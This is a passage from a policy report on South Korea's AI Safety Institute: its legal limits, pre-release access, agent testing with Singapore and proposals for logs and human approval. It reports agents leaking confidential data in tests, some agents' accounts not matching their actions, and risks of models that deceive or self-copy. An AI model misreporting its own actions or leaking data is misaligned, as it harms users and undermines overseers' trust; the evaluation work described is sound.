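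As an example of how the gaps affect individuals, Lee cites xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such a picture and could lead to a fine for xAI if the label were missing, but it does not protect the person in the picture. Victims have some protection under Korean criminal law, which punishes people who make or view sexual deepfakes. Workers may gain some protection from a bill by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, which would classify AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management as high-impact.

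The export argument is about what companies gain, so it doesn't address these people's concerns. Kim's lecture comes closer, as does his warning in the November interview with 김 that people who never use AI can suffer from tasks that others give it.

### Recognition abroad

In November 2026, Kim still described foreign authorities' acceptance of Korean test results as a goal, and he named no authority that accepted them. His institute has worked with a Singaporean research body on testing AI agents, and it belongs to the ten-member international network of safety institutes.

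Kim has played down doubts about the global network of AI safety institutes. Yoo (2025) reported in *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network* that when the Trump administration renamed the American institute in June 2025, Kim expected no major effect and took the change as a sign that the United States still meant to lead. That October, he said that cooperation remained strong and that Britain would take over the leadership. Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that the institutes were by then turning from the theoretical threats of large models to security risks such as malicious use. Kim planned to spend a sharply increased 2026 budget on more testing capacity and partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI.

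Closer cooperation should make the institutes' tests more alike. But a foreign institute's approval of Kim's methods would not oblige its country's regulator to accept his results. The regulator would have to decide to accept them, or governments would have to agree on it.

Kim points out that the same AI can do well on safety in English and worse in Korean, so a foreign score cannot establish how safe it is for Korean users. This is a good reason to test in Korean, but a French regulator could use the same reasoning to discount a Korean score. Tests of whether a model can hack into a computer system probably depend less on language. Countries might accept one another's results for those tests and run the language-dependent ones themselves. Companies would still face some tests in every market, though fewer than now.

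## What the institute does and what it cannot do, November 2026

Kim described the institute's role in an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026. The institute evaluates risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release an AI product or restrict its dangerous functions. The institute does not license AI products and cannot stop them.

The AI Basic Act has no approval procedure for new models. The minister can order a company to correct a breach of the Act, but a bad test result is not in itself a breach. If the institute found that a chatbot gave usable instructions for making a poison, the company would usually decide alone how to respond.

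### What it has tested

By early August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), which cites the science ministry. The institute had tested none of them before release.

In November, Kim said the institute's main achievements included evaluations done before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, but both can be true, because an organisation can have a service tested before launch even if the underlying model has been public for months. Some of the work may also date from after August. Testing a service before launch is useful because the organisation can still change or drop it, but it may come too late to affect the model's release.

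The institute also ran safety evaluations for the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a government contest to choose the country's leading home-grown models. Four teams competed in the second round in August 2026, and one was to be eliminated. The scoring gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' judgements (서효빈, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*). Safety was not a separate category. The experts may have considered the institute's findings, but the scheme did not specify how many points an unsafe model would lose.

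The gap Kim sees between a model's safety in English and in Korean probably comes partly from training. Developers have far more English than Korean text for teaching a model what to refuse, and a model that learns to refuse a request in English may not refuse the same request in Korean. The institute has worked on this problem with its British, Japanese and Singaporean counterparts, using models from two foreign developers, MLex reported in *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*.

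A safety test translated from English would still miss some local dangers, because its writers would have had little reason to include questions about, for example, how to cheat a Korean tenant out of a deposit. In June 2026 the telecommunications company KT released a safety benchmark that covers rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islets. KT tested 12 models with 14,135 samples, according to Asia Economy's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*.

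### Watching agents finish a task

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, need a different kind of test because an agent can do something harmful along the way and still give a harmless final answer. Kim therefore wants testers to watch agents use their tools in a simulated environment until the task is finished. For hacking, testers would check whether an agent can find a weakness, enter the system and reach its target, which is much harder than solving separate security puzzles.

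The institute and its Singaporean counterpart have tested agents for data leaks in this way. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave a first summary in January, and Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) published the full results in June in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute designed six everyday tasks, such as processing a refund or booking a flight. They tested whether the agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with nobody trying to hijack them.

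In one task, an assistant at Global Mavens has to schedule a meeting with Volono Labs and email everyone a summary of their last meeting. The notes include a reminder to decide whether to sue Volono, which the assistant should send only to the three Global Mavens employees. If it attaches the full notes to the general email, it may do everything the user asked but also reveal the possible lawsuit to Volono.

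The agent repeatedly chooses a step, calls a tool such as the calendar, and reads the result. One language model plays the user and, with separate instructions, grades the record of the run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. To check whether an email contained a password, the grader looks at the text the agent passed to the email program. If the agent never sent the email, that criterion doesn't count toward the safety score. The institutes also counted how often this happened because, otherwise, an agent that fails early can look safe.

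Each of three models attempted each of the 12 tasks ten times in each institute's environment. Of these 720 runs, 703 ended within the set limits. The table pools Baek and colleagues' results for the two sets of tasks and shows the share of the 703 runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed weights) | 19.0% | 17.5% |
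| B (closed weights) | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| C (open weights) | 21.4% | 22.5% |

The agents were fully correct and fully safe in 189 of the 703 runs, or 27%. In every set of runs, they met at least 74% of the individual correctness criteria and 80% of the safety criteria. But one leaked password can do harm, so the 27% figure is more useful to anyone thinking of giving an agent access to their email. In a Korean task that involved writing up security flaws, only 10% of runs were fully safe, though the models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria.

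The two institutes also got different results on Singapore's six tasks, where Model B had a perfect record in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. They used the same model, tasks and grader but built their environments separately, with different limits on run length and different ways of consulting the simulated user. A company with a poor score could reasonably ask how much of it was due to the test rather than the agent.

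Kim says that longer tasks and repeated runs also make evaluation more expensive. The larger 2026 budget he had mentioned to Yoo in October 2025 would help pay for this. According to ITIF, the government's total AI budget was due to rise from 3.3 trillion won to 10.1 trillion in 2026, so the institute was growing along with most of the field. The institute's increase evidently did not cover everything it wanted, because Kim was still asking for a test facility in November 2026.

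### From confidential results to published ones

In January 2025 Kim told Asia Economy that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential. He said in the same interview that institutions used different criteria and tools, which makes scores easy to misread. Confidentiality also helps an institute that depends on companies' consent, since a company risks less by handing over a model if a bad result stays private.

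The institute has since moved away from that plan. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kakao's model Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so beating them was a modest achievement. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이나연, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the institute decided to publish its results gradually, including those for open-source models.

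The ministry told Money Today in August that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted two British projects, both joint with the United States, and none in Japan, Singapore or the EU. Its Korean example was still Kanana. The Kanana result was favourable to a company that had signed the institute's cooperation memorandum on opening day, and it does not show how the worst of the 42 models did. The agent study gives far more detail about its methods and includes poor results, but it does not name the models, so someone choosing an agent for an office cannot use it to avoid a bad one.

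Public pressure may help. The government released scores from the foundation-model contest later in August, after complaints about "blind evaluation", according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

### Access to models before release

Kim said the institute still has to solve the problem of getting access to models. Companies do not invite it in just because it wants to evaluate their models, he said, and it would have to secure access through diplomacy and legislation while improving its own skills.

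Other countries' institutes already have some access to models before release. A centre in the US Department of Commerce tests unreleased models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models before release. Britain's institute received a new OpenAI model early and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

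In South Korea, a developer can agree to such a test under the current law, but the government has no legal way to require one. The safety duty for high-performance AI requires developers to send the ministry documents about their precautions, but not to hand over the model. Under Article 40, the minister can carry out inspections only when a breach is suspected. Compulsory access would therefore require an amendment to the law. The ministry did not answer Money Today's question about whether it would introduce an American-style system.

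One bill could become the basis for it. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers proposed letting the state designate and manage models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. 안's summary of the bill doesn't mention a right to test these models before release. The government would need to know what a model can do before designating it, so without such a right it could have trouble acting in time. Requiring developers to report worrying results from their own tests would partly solve this.

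Even a strong Korean statute might achieve little with a foreign developer, which could delay its launch in South Korea. Some access also depends on the developer's home government. Korea AISI's fifth *AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) connects Anthropic's Mythos models with American export controls imposed in June 2026. If the US government restricts who may use a model, the developer's goodwill is not enough, and diplomacy becomes the more promising of Kim's two routes.

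### Testing after release

ITIF proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute would test models already in use in high-impact sectors. It argues that behaviour depends on the setting, so a model that looks safe in a laboratory may perform very differently in a hospital or a bank. The institute would also check whether users can understand a system's output and how much energy the system consumes. In exchange, the Assembly would drop the computing threshold from the safety duty.

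The institute was already evaluating public models, so the amendment would partly confirm existing practice. It would add a clear mandate to follow up on incidents and publish results, which the institute could use whether or not the threshold stayed. Access is also easier after release, because testers can query a public model as any customer would. They would still need a hospital's consent to study how its doctors use the model.

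Testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it when a company cannot undo the release. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall open weights, the files that let anyone run a model, once people have downloaded them. Participants at the White House meeting nevertheless discussed leaving open-weight models out of early testing. South Korea would need a wider rule to catch dangerous abilities in such models.

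### A test facility and private evaluators

The institute has asked the government for a facility that Korean companies could share, with computers for running models, tools for testing them, and no connection to outside networks. An agent under test can do damage if it reaches real systems, so in the joint study the institutes ran most of the agents' tools on local servers. They could not easily imitate the messaging service Slack, however, so the agents posted to a real workspace.

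This request needs money more than legislation, because Article 24 already provides for facilities and equipment to test AI. The government's plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Ministry of Science and ICT and the presidential AI committee, 2026), includes related projects. In one of them, the National Intelligence Service is to build a testbed for simulated attacks on public-sector AI by mid-2027. Companies may be more willing to bring an unreleased model to a research institute than to an intelligence agency, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

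Kim also wants private firms to do much of the testing, and he says that the institute cannot do every evaluation itself. An expert on chemical weapons, for example, is unlikely to know much about teenagers' addiction to chatbots. The law already provides a basis for private testing in Article 30, which supports voluntary testing and certification, with financial help for small companies.

Singapore has such firms, including AIDX, which has about 10,000 test cases covering risks such as threatening content and cultural bias, according to 정 (2026) in *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'*. Its chief executive points out that a service built on a safe model is not necessarily safe. South Korea has at least one such firm, Selectstar, which looks for weaknesses in the AI services that companies use, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*.

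The main danger is that evaluators will be too lenient with the companies that pay them. The institute could reduce this risk by checking a sample of their work, though the Act does not clearly give it that job. The conflict of interest is stronger when companies test their own models. In August 2026 Kakao announced that two of its small models had come first in a safety comparison on its own platform, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Kakao had released the models three weeks earlier. It promised to assess future models before release, which would be more useful, especially if an outside evaluator repeated the tests.

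### Permissions, approval and logs

For agents already in use, Kim wants companies to limit in advance what information an agent can access and what it can do. Kim also wants a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. The Act requires human oversight only of high-impact AI, which usually won't include an agent that books holidays or tidies a hard drive, so a general approval rule would need a new law.

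A bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed on 25 June 2026 covers part of this. It would require companies to set an agent's permissions beforehand and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems but, as 안 describes it, would not require approval of particular actions. Under the government's AI plan, the science ministry and the privacy commission were also due to draw up measures by the end of 2026 against agents' misuse of permissions. Those measures could recommend approval of particular actions, but making it binding on all agents would require legislation.

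The joint study suggests adding outgoing messages to Kim's list of irreversible actions. A person who read the email to Volono before it went out could have removed the notes. Approval would not catch an agent that reads more private data than it needs, because nothing has been sent or deleted yet. People also stop reading if they have to approve something every minute. Kim's proposal to have a second AI watch the first would help with the volume of approvals, but Baek and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes misinterpreted what had happened.

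Kim would also require a log of the instructions an agent received and the actions it took. After an accident, investigators could use it to determine whether the cause was a bad instruction or a bad decision by the AI. The agent's own account is not enough, because in the joint study some agents' claims did not match their actions. He also wants procedures for obtaining information from other countries when an accident there harms people in South Korea.

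The present law also does not require companies to log everything an agent does. Companies with high-impact AI must keep records of their safety measures for five years, and the minister can demand existing data when investigating a suspected breach, but a company may never have recorded what its agent did. A logging duty would need legislation, and help from foreign companies would probably also need agreements with their governments. The law should limit who can read the logs and how long companies keep them, since an agent's log may contain its user's emails and card numbers.

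### Reports from the public

The institute plans to open an AI safety portal in early 2027 at the earliest. People will be able to report dangerous cases there, and the institute will give them information or refer them to the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and risks. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned.

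Neither project appears to need a new law, because both fit the institute's task of analysing risks. The reports should help the institute find problems that nobody thought to test for. They will not show how common a problem is, because the 80 volunteers and the website's visitors are not a representative sample. The institute also cannot make a company answer a complaint or compensate anyone. A person whose AI agent emptied a bank account could use the portal to find out which agency to contact, but the outcome would depend on that agency.

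### Can it work without compulsion?

There are good reasons to rely on voluntary cooperation. A legal order can make a company hand over a model, but testers also need its engineers to explain how the model works and where they suspect it is weak. Companies are more likely to discuss this with researchers than with a body that can fine them. Britain's institute began with voluntary agreements and has tested leading models before release. Korean developers also have reasons to cooperate, since they could advertise the results and, if the government builds the facility, use its expensive equipment.

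The government could also require a safety evaluation as a condition of funding national models or buying AI for public bodies. A July 2026 bill moves in this direction by requiring public institutions to carry out a security review before using AI. Such conditions would give the institute regular work without making it a regulator.

Voluntary access is much less reliable for the most dangerous cases. The national-level risks in Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. A developer that suspects its model has such an ability may want help, but it may also fear a delayed launch. The institute cannot make that developer take part, and a refusal need not become public.

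The institute can probably do most of the evaluation Kim describes without compulsory powers, at least for Korean companies. Investigating accidents is harder because a company whose agent has just caused serious harm has the strongest reason to withhold its logs, and the institute can only request them. The minister could demand the logs if a breach of the Act were suspected, but the ministry generally refrains from investigating during the grace period. A narrow duty to preserve logs and hand them over after a serious accident would help the institute more than a general power to inspect every new model, and it would place little burden on careful companies.
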